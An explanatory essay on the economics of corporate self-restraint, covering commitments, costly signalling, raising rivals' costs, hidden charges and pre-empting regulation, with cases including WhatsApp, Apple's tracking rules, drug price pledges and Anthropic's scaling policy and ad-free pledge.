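WhatsApp's founders, Jan Koum and Brian Acton, had spent a combined 20 years at Yahoo, where part of their work was selling advertising, and they wanted a business without it. In a public statement that Gruber (2025) dates to 2012, Koum told users that WhatsApp had no interest in their data and that it charged them so it could do without ads. The service cost $1 a year after a free first year. Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) includes the full statement.

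Facebook, whose business depended on advertising, bought WhatsApp in 2014. Jim Goetz of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote then that Facebook had assured the founders it would keep the service free of ads (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *WhatsApp introduces ads, fulfilling a plan its cofounders hated*). In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its fee, partly because many of its nearly 1 billion users had no bank card (Fortune, 2016). The fee was supposed to make ads unnecessary. That August WhatsApp asked users to accept new terms under which Facebook could use their WhatsApp information to target ads on its own network. Existing users who objected had to find a box and untick it (Fortune, 2016).

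Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018, after long disputes with Facebook over data and advertising. Acton had suggested charging for messages beyond a free allowance, but Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, replied that this wouldn't scale, which Acton took to mean it wouldn't make as much money. WhatsApp introduced ads in June 2025, in a part of the app that 1.5 billion people used every day.

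The founders could keep their promise only while they controlled the company. A service without ads may also be worth most to a buyer that can add them, just as Elhauge's timber company may be worth most to a rival that would cut down the trees. Even so, the first ads did not appear until 11 years after the sale, and Meta, formerly Facebook, keeps them out of personal chats. The founders' promise at the time of the sale, "absolutely no ads interrupting your communication", therefore still holds if read narrowly.

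The AI company Anthropic made its promise in a policy that its own board could amend. In 2023 it said it would not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to pausing training if security fell behind, but a footnote let it lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, kept the existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones planned for later into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. Its main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic's announcement of the change (2026) also cited slow government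 action and tests that often could not show whether a model had become dangerous.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's RSP would have required security against state-level attackers once AI dramatically accelerated AI research, but the February 2026 version only recommends this to the industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met a later version of that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund note that some people lost trust in the company because it had let its promise to pause seem firmer than it was. Williams and Freund themselves had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave a promise in place that it would not follow.

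### When binding costs too much

A firm that binds itself may later need the option it gave up. Suppose the seller of the everlasting machine must decide whether to promise to keep its price at 10 before it knows whether a better product will take away its hundred keenest buyers. If it makes the promise and then loses those buyers, it sells nothing. Without the promise, it could still earn 400 by selling to the other hundred at 4.

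Binding still pays if the chance of losing those buyers is below about 31%. At 20%, the bound firm earns 800 on average and the free firm earns 736. At 40%, the bound firm earns 600 and the free firm earns 652. A firm in a fast-changing industry therefore has good reason to promise less.

It could also promise not to discount unless the better product appears. If the chance of that is 20%, this promise would earn 880 on average, more than either simpler choice. But customers must be able to check for themselves whether the condition has been met. If the firm alone decides whether a rival's product is good enough to count, it will claim that one does as soon as it has sold the first hundred machines. Customers who foresee this will treat the promise as worthless.

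A costly condition can also distort what the firm reports. Williams and Freund mention the argument that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They also point out that relying on the footnote would have given the company a reason to play down how much risk its own models added.

In its 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when every competitor with comparably powerful models can show strong safeguards. These conditions address the complaint that pausing alone would achieve little, but Anthropic judges for itself whether they are met. The April 2026 revision gives outsiders more say over who checks the company's reasoning by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the board, approve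 the external reviewers of its risk reports.

A firm can hold back without binding itself to keep doing so. In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive described its latest voluntary steps as ones it hoped to formalise over time, and proposed legislation to control the pace of AI development. A law would take the power to decide on releases away from the company and also bind its American competitors.

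## Restraint as a signal that rivals cannot afford to copy

A firm that holds back without binding itself can still signal that it is trustworthy if a less trustworthy firm could not afford to copy its restraint.

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence used education to show when people should believe a signal. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart, so they pay 2 to anyone with a degree and 1 to everyone else. The degree teaches nothing useful. A less able worker would need a raise of at least 1.5 to make the effort of getting it worthwhile, and the degree raises her pay by only 1, so she doesn't get it. An able worker finds studying half as hard, so a raise of 0.75 would be enough, and she gets the degree. Employers then find that graduates are in fact abler.

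According to Spence, a signal can reveal a hidden quality only if it costs less for people who have that quality than for people who lack it. Even a large sacrifice doesn't show who has the quality if it costs everyone the same.

### A pledge that only one firm can afford

Suppose customers will pay a firm 5 more if they believe it is trustworthy. A firm can try to convince them by pledging to give up a profitable practice. The pledge costs a trustworthy firm 2, because it would have used the practice sparingly anyway, and it costs an exploitative firm 8.

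| | Trustworthy firm | Exploitative firm |
|---|---|---|
| Extra income if customers believe it | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the pledge | 2 | 8 |
| Net result of pledging | +3 | −3 |

Only the trustworthy firm makes the pledge, so customers are right to believe it. This works because the extra 5 that customers would pay is more than the pledge costs the trustworthy firm but less than it would cost the other firm. If customers would pay only 1 more, neither firm would pledge, and if they would pay 9 more, both would.

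The exploitative firm bears the cost of 8 only if it keeps the pledge. If it could pledge, collect the 5 and secretly carry on as before, pledging would cost it almost nothing. The signal therefore depends on customers noticing a breach, or on a device such as a deposit that makes the pledge binding.

Now suppose the pledge costs a trustworthy firm 1 and an exploitative firm 3. If customers pay 5 extra to firms that pledge, both kinds of firm gain by pledging. But customers will pay less once exploitative firms pledge too. Suppose 30 firms out of 100 are trustworthy, and the extra price is 5 multiplied by the chance that a pledging firm is one of them. If all 100 pledged, that chance would be 30% and the extra price only 1.50, which would not cover an exploitative firm's cost. Exploitative firms therefore stop pledging until only 20 of them still do. At that point, 60% of the pledging firms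 are trustworthy and 40% are exploitative. Customers pay 3 extra, so the exploitative firms that pledge just break even.

A trustworthy firm can stop exploitative firms from copying its pledge by making the pledge stricter. If a pledge twice as strict costs the trustworthy firm 2 and an exploitative firm 6, exploitative firms drop out, because 6 is more than customers will ever pay for trust. The trustworthy firm's net gain rises from 2 to 3, even though its pledge costs twice as much.

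Signalling can also leave trustworthy firms worse off. If 80 out of 100 firms were trustworthy and no firm could pledge, customers would pay every firm an extra 4. When pledges cost trustworthy firms 2 and exploitative firms 8, a trustworthy firm keeps only an extra 3 after paying for its pledge. It can't stop pledging, because customers would then assume it was exploitative.

### Why firms renounce what they earn least from

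In the example, the costs differ because the firms differ in character, but real firms also differ in what they sell, which can produce the same costs.

Suppose two firms are equally greedy. One sells subscriptions and could make only 2 from advertising. The other has a huge audience that pays nothing, and could make 8. If customers will pay 5 more to a firm that renounces advertising, the subscription firm will renounce it and the other won't. Customers can conclude only that the subscription firm had little to gain from advertising, not that it has better morals.

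That still helps them predict whether they will see ads next year, but not whether the firm will make subscriptions hard to cancel. If its audience grows until the firm could make 8 from ads, the pledge will cost more than it brings in.

A firm that can choose among several pledges that would impress customers equally will choose the one that costs it least. Firms therefore tend to give up things that were never a large part of their business, as when the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling cigarettes. A sacrifice is better evidence of a firm's character when similar firms earn a lot from what it gave up.

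### Better products and weaker rivals

Some customers prefer the restrained product itself. A viewer who dislikes commercials may pay extra for television without them, whatever she thinks of the broadcaster's honesty. One way to distinguish this from signalling is to imagine a customer who already knows everything about the firm. She would still pay more for a product she prefers, but not for a signal.

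A firm can also profit from a limit that hurts its competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a large firm can supply a product for 8 per unit, while its smaller competitors have costs of 10. They charge 10, so the large firm does too, selling 100 units and earning 200. Then it persuades the industry to adopt a strict labelling standard, which adds 0.50 to its own cost per unit and 2 to theirs. The competitors now have to charge 12, so the large firm can charge 12 too. Even if its sales fall to 80 units, it earns 3.50 on each, or 280 in total. If sales stayed the same, it would gain whenever the standard raised the market price by more than it raised the firm's own cost per unit.

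The large firm comes out ahead at once, so this isn't, strictly speaking, self-restraint. But an outsider who notices only the extra 0.50 may think the firm is making a sacrifice.

The three explanations differ on what happens when rivals have to accept the same limit:

| Explanation | Why the firm gains | If every rival has the same limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Customers infer that it is trustworthy | The limit no longer sets the firm apart |
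| Preferred product | Customers like the limit itself | Customers still benefit, but the firm can charge less for it |
| Raising rivals' costs | Competitors lose sales or charge more | The firm gains if the limit costs them more |

A firm that limits itself to send a signal should be happy for its rivals not to adopt the same limit. If it instead wants to raise their costs, it needs a way to impose the limit on them, and it would prefer to be exempt itself.

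### Apple's limits on tracking

In April 2021 Apple began enforcing App Tracking Transparency, which requires iPhone and iPad apps to ask permission before tracking a user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the app cannot read the identifier that lets advertisers recognise the same device in different apps.

Many users evidently welcomed the choice. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) gives reported consent rates of 11 to 15% after the launch and an industry average of 38% in early 2026. In *Let's Not Get Competitive About Tracking Mobile Users*, the American privacy group EPIC defended the feature as a long-awaited break for users. Germany's data protection authorities also view it favourably, partly because some apps don't fully comply with privacy law. There is good reason to think Apple gave its customers something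 they wanted, although the wording of the request probably pushed some towards refusing.

Apple gave up very little money. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app, but it generally gets no share of what apps earn from advertising. The companies selling the advertising lost money, above all Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, Dave Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would cost Meta about $10 billion that year, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue.

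Meta's revenue fell from $117.9 billion in 2021 to $116.6 billion in 2022, its first annual decline. But the $10 billion is Meta's own estimate of the damage from Apple's rule, and the company had an interest in blaming Apple for a bad year in which it was also losing users' time to TikTok. Its revenue recovered to $134.9 billion in 2023, so any damage from the rule did not stop its growth for long.

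Apple sells advertising too, mainly in its App Store. In October 2021 the Financial Times published figures from Branch, a company that measures which ads lead people to download apps. Apple's own ads accounted for 58% of the iPhone downloads that followed a click on an ad, up from 17% a year earlier. Some of that increase may not be real, because the new rule also made it harder to trace downloads to other companies' ads.

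In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared versions of 1,759 apps from before and after the change. They found that the rule stopped apps from reading the identifier, but many apps still collected enough other information about a device to recognise it. Apple also did some tracking of its own, and its definition of tracking left out data that a company collects within its own services, an exception worth most to a company with many services.

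Apple might also have hoped to collect more commission, since apps that earned less from ads might charge their users instead. Reinhold Kesler tested this by comparing apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's over four years. According to PPC Land, Kesler found that Apple's rule raised the likelihood that an app charged an upfront price by only 0.071 percentage points, or about 7 apps in every 10,000. This figure leaves out subscriptions and purchases inside apps.

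The rule works less well as a signal of Apple's character. Google would lose far more by imposing the same limit on Android phones, so the costs differ as Spence's condition requires, but they differ because Apple mostly sells devices and Google mostly sells ads. How Apple behaved in its own advertising, where privacy would have cost it money, is a better test of its character.

Apple asked for consent more gently for its own ads. It does not combine data from different companies for these ads, so instead of the tracking request it shows users a separate one about "personalised ads". *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the writer Nick Heer, who noticed that Apple put the option to refuse at the top of the request for other companies' apps and at the bottom of the request for its own ads. Customers who took the tracking rule as proof that Apple put privacy first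 would not have expected this difference.

### What the competition authorities decided

Several European competition authorities investigated whether Apple was using privacy to disadvantage other companies. France fined it €150 million in March 2025. The French authority accepted that protecting privacy was a legitimate aim, but found that Apple had made the process needlessly complex for other companies' apps and had favoured its own advertising, according to LexBlog's *French Competition Authority Fines Apple €150 Million* (2025). A Paris judge still declined to suspend the feature in January 2026, according to an update cited in Tsai's *Europe vs. App Tracking Transparency*.

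The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million in December for abusing a dominant position. It objected mainly that many apps had to ask users for consent twice, once to satisfy privacy law and again to satisfy Apple.

In February 2025 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, said that Apple might be breaking the law by setting stricter criteria for others than for itself. Reuters' *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026) describes the authority's concern that Apple's own apps had more favourable consent requests. The authority objected to details such as a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", which appeared only in the request for other companies' apps. It closed the case in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple rejected the authority's assessment but agreed to drop the hand and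 the word, make the two requests more alike, and let apps use up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. These commitments last seven years.

Apple has since announced a revised request for the European Union, and *En Europe, Apple sera un peu moins alarmiste sur ces apps* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that it will be mandatory in five countries. Apple may also have to pay damages. ZAW (2026), the German advertising industry's trade body, argues that the German decision gives companies a substantial basis for claims, although the authority never formally established an infringement. In Britain, a former antitrust official has brought a $2.7 billion class action on behalf of app developers, according to AppleInsider's *Apple sued over App Tracking Transparency in $2.7 billion class action* (2026).

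Andreas Mundt, who heads the German authority, said that Apple may protect its users better than the law requires, as long as it does not treat its own services better than its competitors'. That standard distinguishes offering a product that users prefer from raising rivals' costs, without requiring proof of what Apple's managers intended. By that standard, Apple's rule did both, because it gave users a protection that many of them wanted but did not treat Apple's own advertising the way it treated everyone else's.

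### A pledge not to carry ads

Anthropic refuses to put advertising in its AI assistant, Claude, but its rivals remain free to advertise in theirs. In *Claude is a space to think*, published in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "Claude will remain ad-free", with no sponsored links beside conversations and no advertisers' influence on answers. It argued that people tell an assistant things they would not type into a search engine, and that ads would reward keeping them talking. It also promised to be open about its reasons if it needs to revisit the approach. The pledge still held in late November 2026, when Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggested that going public could test it. The pledge has probably cost Anthropic little so far. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, reports that all of that half-year revenue came from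 metered use and subscriptions. In MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the analyst Nate Elliott calls Claude uncompetitive as a consumer platform.

The same pledge would cost OpenAI more, much as it would cost the firm with the huge free audience more than the subscription firm. *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* notes that OpenAI had announced plans for advertising in ChatGPT shortly before Anthropic's statement, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the ads on ChatGPT's free and low-cost tiers. Customers can reasonably infer that an assistant funded by businesses and subscribers will stay free of ads for now, and some will pay for that alone. The pledge is weak evidence, however, of which company is more honest in general.

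### When honesty sends customers to a rival

All of this assumes that customers will buy from a firm once they believe it is the trustworthy one. But in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006), Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed that customers who learn about a hidden charge may prefer to stay with the firm that hides it.

Suppose it costs a hotel 100 to provide a room. Parking costs the hotel nothing extra, but the hotel charges guests 30 for it and doesn't tell them until they arrive. Half the guests are naive and never think about parking when they book. The other half know about the charge and park a few streets away, a nuisance they would pay 10 to avoid.

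Hotels compete for guests by cutting the room price. Since half the guests pay 30 for parking, a hotel collects an average of 15 per guest on top of the room price, so competition pushes that price down to 85. Naive guests fund the savvy guests' discount, because a naive guest pays 115 while a savvy guest pays 85 and puts up with a nuisance worth 10, for a total of 95.

An honest hotel now opens with free parking and a room price of 100, the lowest it can afford. If it says nothing about its rivals' parking charges, naive guests compare 100 with 85 and book elsewhere. Suppose it therefore runs a campaign to warn everyone about those charges, and every guest believes it.

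The guests who used to be naive are now savvy. They choose the rival because they can book its room for 85 and park a few streets away, for a total of 95, instead of paying 100 at the honest hotel. To win them over, the honest hotel would have to charge less than 95 and lose more than 5 on every room. Its campaign makes the rival lose 15 on each guest who has learned to avoid the parking charge, but brings the honest hotel no income. If the rival eventually made parking free too and charged 100 for the room, the two hotels would have the same offer, but the honest one would have paid for the campaign.

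No hotel therefore gains by exposing the charges, even though it is free to do so and guests would believe it. This is a more serious problem for restraint than customers' disbelief, which a stronger signal can overcome. Here, a stronger signal would only help more people learn how to get a cheap room.

The argument depends on the charge being cheap to avoid. In the example, the rival's room is 15 cheaper than the honest hotel's, and parking elsewhere is a nuisance worth only 10. If the nuisance were worth 20, an informed guest would compare 100 with 105 and choose the honest hotel, which could charge up to 105 and make a profit. In general, the honest firm wins informed customers when avoiding the hidden charge costs them more than the discount it pays for:

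cost of avoiding the charge > share of naive customers × hidden charge.

The honest hotel also does better when fewer naive guests pay for its rivals' discount. If only 20% of guests were naive, the rivals' rooms would cost 94. An informed guest who parked elsewhere would then face a total cost of 104, so the honest hotel would be the better deal at 100 with free parking. Weak competition has a similar effect. If the rivals kept most of the parking money as profit and charged 95 for a room, informed guests would again prefer the honest hotel.

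Many kinds of exploitation are hard for customers to avoid even when they know about them. A passenger who learns that an airline skimps on maintenance cannot do the maintenance herself. But customers of the photograph service, which costs 10 to run and could make 4 by selling a customer's data, can encrypt their photographs before uploading them. If half of a rival's customers do this and the rest don't think about their data, competition drives the rival's price down to 8. Informed customers' choice then depends on how much of a nuisance encryption is. If the nuisance is worth 1 a year, the rival with encryption comes to 9, and they will choose it over the private service at 10.40. If the nuisance is worth 3, the rival with encryption comes to 11, and anyone who would pay at least 2.40 to keep her photographs private will choose the private service.

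## Restraint to head off regulation and boycotts

Customers who dislike what every firm in a market does can press for a law instead of looking for a better firm. Firms can make such a law less likely or milder by restraining themselves first. Herbert Phillips, technical director of the American trade association for home appliances, thought the only way for his industry to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government".

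Restraint that heads off regulation can pay even if it never brings the firm an extra sale. The firm only has to convince the people who could bring about a law that pursuing one is no longer worth the trouble.

### Why it helps to give opponents part of what they want

In the model that Maxwell and colleagues circulated in 1998 and published in 2000, firms first decide how far to cut their pollution beyond what the law requires. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise politically, which requires learning how the pollution affects them, working out which rules would help and agreeing on a strategy. If they organise, they lobby for a stricter law while the firms lobby against it. The firms then compete under whatever law results.

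Suppose there is only one firm, and a campaign would certainly lead to a law making it cut pollution by 10 units. Each unit cut is worth 1 to consumers and costs the firm 1. Consumers will campaign only if they gain more than they spend on organising.

| Consumers' cost of organising | Cut that keeps them from campaigning | What the firm gains by moving first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | Nothing, because nobody would campaign anyway |
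| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Suppose a law would make a firm cut 10 units, each worth 1 to consumers. If organising to win the law would cost consumers 12, they won't fight for it, so the firm does nothing. If organising would cost 4, the firm can cut 6 units voluntarily. The law would then gain consumers only 4 more, no more than they would spend to win it, so they don't organise, and the firm has cut 6 units instead of 10. If organising would cost almost nothing, the firm would have to make nearly the whole cut to prevent the law, so it has little reason to move first. Even a small chance that the law would fail could persuade it to wait.

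A firm usually deters a rival from entering its market by making entry less rewarding, for example by building so much capacity that the newcomer could not make a profit. This does not change what the newcomer can earn elsewhere. A voluntary cut in pollution instead discourages consumers from campaigning by making it more attractive to stay out of politics, since they breathe the cleaner air either way. If organising a campaign costs 4, a voluntary cut of 6 raises their payoff for staying out from 0 to 6, while their payoff for campaigning stays at 6 after that cost.

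Like any commitment, the restraint has to be hard to reverse. Maxwell and colleagues therefore assume that the firm binds itself, for instance by building cleaner equipment into its factory. A timber company could also bind itself by selling an environmental group the right to decide how its land is logged.

### When both sides can gain

The example fixes the legal limit at 10, but in the full model the limit depends on how hard each side lobbies, which voluntary restraint changes. Consumers who already have cleaner air gain less from further cuts, so they lobby less. A firm that has already made the cheapest cuts would find further ones expensive, so it lobbies harder. The law would then require smaller additional cuts, but the total cut could still be larger than if the firm had done nothing voluntarily.

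Suppose each unit that the firm cuts voluntarily raises the total cut after a campaign by 0.2, and a campaign still costs 4. A voluntary cut of 6 no longer prevents a campaign, because a campaign would bring the total to 11.2, which is worth 7.2 to consumers after its cost. The firm has to cut 7.5. Both sides gain, because consumers get 7.5 instead of the 6 they would have netted by campaigning against a firm that had cut nothing, and the firm cuts 7.5 units instead of 10.

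Maxwell and colleagues prove that this happens whenever firms pre-empt a law, as long as neither side's lobbying has much effect on how well the other side's lobbying works. Without that condition, voluntary restraint could weaken the consumers' position. If each voluntary unit lowered the total after a campaign by 0.2, the firm could deter a campaign by cutting only 5 units, and consumers would have done better to campaign at the start.

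The result compares restraint with a political fight, which may itself produce too weak a law. Consumers greatly outnumber firms, so each consumer has more reason than each firm to leave the lobbying to others. In the model, lobbying therefore leads to less protection than would be best for consumers and firms together. Voluntary restraint can lead to even less, though both sides may be pleased to have avoided a fight.

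Lowering the cost of organising usually helps consumers, but not always. In the earlier case where each voluntary unit raises the total by 0.2, the firm does nothing when organising costs 12, cuts 7.5 when it costs 4, and cuts 9.5 when it costs 2.4. At a cost of 1, the firm would have to cut 11.25 to prevent a campaign, but only 10 if it waited for the law. It therefore waits, and consumers get 10 but spend 1 on organising, which leaves them with 9 instead of 9.5. This is why Maxwell and colleagues are wary of governments paying for consumers to be represented in regulatory disputes.

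### Bargaining under the threat of a law

A firm can also negotiate with a regulator. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli studied negotiations in which both sides know that the legislature may act if they fail to agree.

Suppose a firm and a regulator are negotiating a voluntary cut, and if the talks fail there is a 50% chance of a law requiring a cut of 10 units. The firm's expected cut without a deal is 5 units, so it will agree to anything up to 5. Passing and enforcing the law would cost the regulator the equivalent of 2 units, leaving a net benefit of 8. The regulator has a 50% chance of getting that benefit, so it will accept anything above 4. They should settle between 4 and 5, depending on who bargains better. If the chance of a law rises to 90%, the range rises to between 7.2 and 9.

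An agreement may also let the firm choose its own methods, which could make each unit 20% cheaper. With a 90% chance of a law, the firm would then accept a cut of up to 11.25 units, more than the law would require. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements could lead to more or less protection, depending partly on the strength of the threat and each side's bargaining power.

In both models, the firm offers little when the threat of a law is weak, but the models differ on who benefits from avoiding one. If the firm moves first, it offers consumers just enough to keep them from campaigning for a law. If it negotiates with a regulator, the regulator can hold out for more.

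### When the threat hangs over a whole industry

A law usually applies to every firm in an industry, so every firm benefits when some of them head it off. Suppose there are five firms, and a law would make each of them cut 10 units, or 50 in total. If campaigning for the law costs consumers as much as 20 units of cuts are worth to them, the firms can prevent the campaign by cutting 30 units between them, or 6 each. The law would then add only 20 more units of cuts, which are worth no more to consumers than the campaign would cost.

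If one firm refuses, the other four can still prevent the law by cutting 7.5 each, which is better for them than the 10 they would face under the law. Each firm would therefore like to free-ride, but if two do, the other three would have to cut 10 each and would gain nothing by preventing the law.

Refusing can be even more tempting in the full model, because a firm that refuses may face a milder law after its rivals have cut their pollution. Maxwell and colleagues show that firms acting separately can pre-empt a law in fewer situations than firms that coordinate. They therefore favour letting firms agree on pollution limits, although competition law may forbid other kinds of joint pledge. But they also cite a study by Seema Arora and Timothy Cason that found voluntary cuts were more common in industries not dominated by a few large firms, so having more firms does not always mean less restraint.

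Credit card companies offer some evidence that one firm's restraint also benefits its rivals. *Coordinating on Lower Prices* (Ellison and Wolfram, 2006) describes Victor Stango's finding that after politicians threatened to cap interest rates on cards, the larger card companies were more likely to reduce theirs. When a company announced a reduction, its share price and those of its competitors rose. A price cut normally hurts competitors, so investors probably thought the reductions made a legal cap less likely.

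An industry can limit free-riding by making restraint a condition of membership in its trade association. After a leak from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, American chemical companies found that the public trusted them about as little as it trusted tobacco companies. Their association required members to join a programme called Responsible Care, partly to head off government intervention (Thomas Lyon, *Regulation*, 2003).

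Lyon gives a contrasting example, the chemical company DuPont, which used restraint to encourage a law. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs earned low profits, and DuPont was ahead of its competitors in developing substitutes. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, it promised to stop making CFCs by 1999, which showed governments that a ban was affordable. In 1990, governments agreed to end production by 2000, and DuPont gained more than any other company.

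Restraint meant to avoid a law may backfire, as DuPont's example suggests, by showing legislators that a stricter rule would cost less than the industry had claimed. The pre-emption model leaves out this risk because everyone in it already knows what restraint costs.

### Toxic chemicals that no law limited

Since 1987 American manufacturers have had to report how much of several hundred toxic chemicals they release. The public first saw the figures in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 of these chemicals whose release was not regulated at the time. Releases of the 17 fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992.

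If firms were trying to head off regulation, they should have polluted less in states where people could organise more easily. The economists measured ease of organising by membership per thousand people in two environmental groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. The average was about 2.2. They compared states' toxic releases per dollar of industrial output, adjusting for income, population and several other differences. One extra member per thousand people was associated with a release rate about 5% below the average.

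Pollution might itself affect how many people join such groups or where they choose to live, so Maxwell and colleagues used the membership predicted from a state's education, voting and other characteristics. But educated states might also have cleaner industry for reasons unrelated to the threat of a law, such as what local workers will put up with. The evidence therefore fits the model but doesn't rule out other explanations.

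In February 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, measured from 1988 levels. The programme offered publicity and some technical help but did not penalise companies that refused. From 1991 to 1994 releases of these chemicals fell by 42%, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies saw the programme as a sign that regulation might follow. Some may simply have wanted the good publicity.

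Other firms may have saved money by polluting less, which would not count as restraint. According to Regulation, Dow Chemical worked with the Natural Resources Defense Council to cut toxic emissions from its Michigan plant by 37%, and saved $5.6 million a year. The council then invited 65 other firms to take part in similar projects, and all declined, so possible savings were evidently not enough to persuade most companies.

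### The drug companies' price pledges

In 1993 American drug companies faced an unusually clear threat of regulation. President Clinton had put his wife, Hillary, in charge of reforming health care, and leaks that spring suggested that her task force wanted to control drug prices. By one estimate, drug companies' shares lost more than 40% of their value relative to the market over the year in which the task force and the White House drew up the plan.

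The drug company Merck promised in 1990 not to raise its prices faster than inflation, but at first no other large company followed. By March 1993 nine companies had made such a promise, and twelve more did so later that year. The industry's trade association asked the Justice Department to let it enforce a common limit, with independent audits and a way to deal with companies that exceeded it. The department refused on 1 October.

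Ellison and Wolfram collected the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs from 23 companies between 1989 and 1996, and measured how much each price changed over six months. They counted different packages and strengths of a drug separately. In the six months to October 1993, while the Justice Department was considering the request, 162 prices changed and 82 of them rose by between 4.15% and 4.25%. Before that, at most one or two prices had risen by 4.2% in any half-year.

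So many identical increases are hard to explain without some kind of coordination. The 4.2% figure is also odd, because general inflation had been no higher than 4% since mid-1991. The only relevant match Ellison and Wolfram could find was the 4.2% rise in drug producers' own prices in 1992, which the head of the trade association mentioned in a speech. If that was the source, the companies were limiting their increases to the rate at which they had already been raising prices.

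Companies with the most to fear from the government might be expected to hold back most. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, gave the government a convenient way to control the prices of drugs that older people use. Companies that earned more of their revenue from these drugs were more likely to keep their price increases to 4.2%, although the statistical evidence was fairly weak. The same companies had been more likely than others to make larger increases in 1992, so their restraint was not simply a habit of keeping prices down.

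Companies with many years left on their patents also had a lot to lose from future price controls. They were no more likely than other companies to choose 4.2%, but they increased their political donations more. Ellison and Wolfram suggest that some companies may have used donations as a substitute for limiting prices.

The pledges may have had less effect on the prices buyers actually paid. Hospitals and pharmacies often negotiate discounts from the list price, so the economists also looked at what buyers paid for antibiotics. Changes in those prices varied less in the six months to October 1993 than a year earlier, but they had already become just as uniform in the six months before. No single figure stood out as clearly as 4.2% did among list-price changes. Politicians and journalists could see list prices, while discounts were mostly private, so a company that wanted to look restrained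 had more reason to limit its list prices.

The episode shows companies responding to a threat, but not whether their response worked. Clinton's plan, published in September 1993, did not include the feared price controls, and Congress abandoned it a year later for many reasons besides drug prices. Ellison and Wolfram found little sign that the companies under most pressure later raised prices faster to make up for their restraint. They also point out that lower prices could have harmed future patients if companies did less research as a result.

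### How much restraint satisfies the public

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used experiments to test how voters, activists and government officials respond to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

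That last result gives firms a reason to pressure those that refuse. In the example with five firms, four could make up for the fifth by cutting more. But if the public judges an industry partly by whether every firm has joined, a single refusal does more damage than the missing units alone would.

The experiments also cast some doubt on the idea that pre-emption benefits both sides. Consumers in the model don't campaign because they have correctly worked out that the effort and expense would outweigh what they could still gain. Telling a researcher that you want a stricter law takes almost no effort, so people in the experiments didn't have that reason to hold back. They may have thought that the remaining problem was small, or that the companies deserved a chance to solve it themselves. If they overestimated what a modest programme would achieve, they could be giving up a law that would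 have been worth campaigning for.

What people tell researchers is limited evidence of what legislatures will do. An official who feels less need for a law may still vote for it if the party wants it, and an activist who loses interest in one company's pollution may start campaigning about another's.

### Restraint to avoid a boycott

Campaigners can threaten a firm without the government's help. In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (2001), David Baron modelled an activist who wants a firm to change how it makes its products and can harm the firm by winning public support. A firm that gives in is protecting its profit, though it may look generous.

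Suppose a clothing company would lose $8 million in sales if the public joined a boycott, and there is a 50% chance of that happening. Its expected loss is $4 million, so it will agree to any demand that costs less, such as better conditions at a supplier's factory. If campaigners ask for changes that cost $5 million, it will refuse and risk the boycott.

The company must also believe that the campaigners would carry out their threat. A boycott takes money and volunteers, and a company can easily ignore campaigners who would give up after a week. Campaigners may have more success if they target a company with a famous brand, even if a lesser-known competitor treats workers worse, because shoppers can more easily avoid a brand they recognize.

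Baron also considers the firm's competitors. If only the clothing company improves its suppliers' factories, its costs rise and its competitors can undercut it. If the campaigners win the same changes from the whole industry, every company's costs rise and prices can rise with them. A company that has given in therefore has reason to want the campaigners to target its competitors next.

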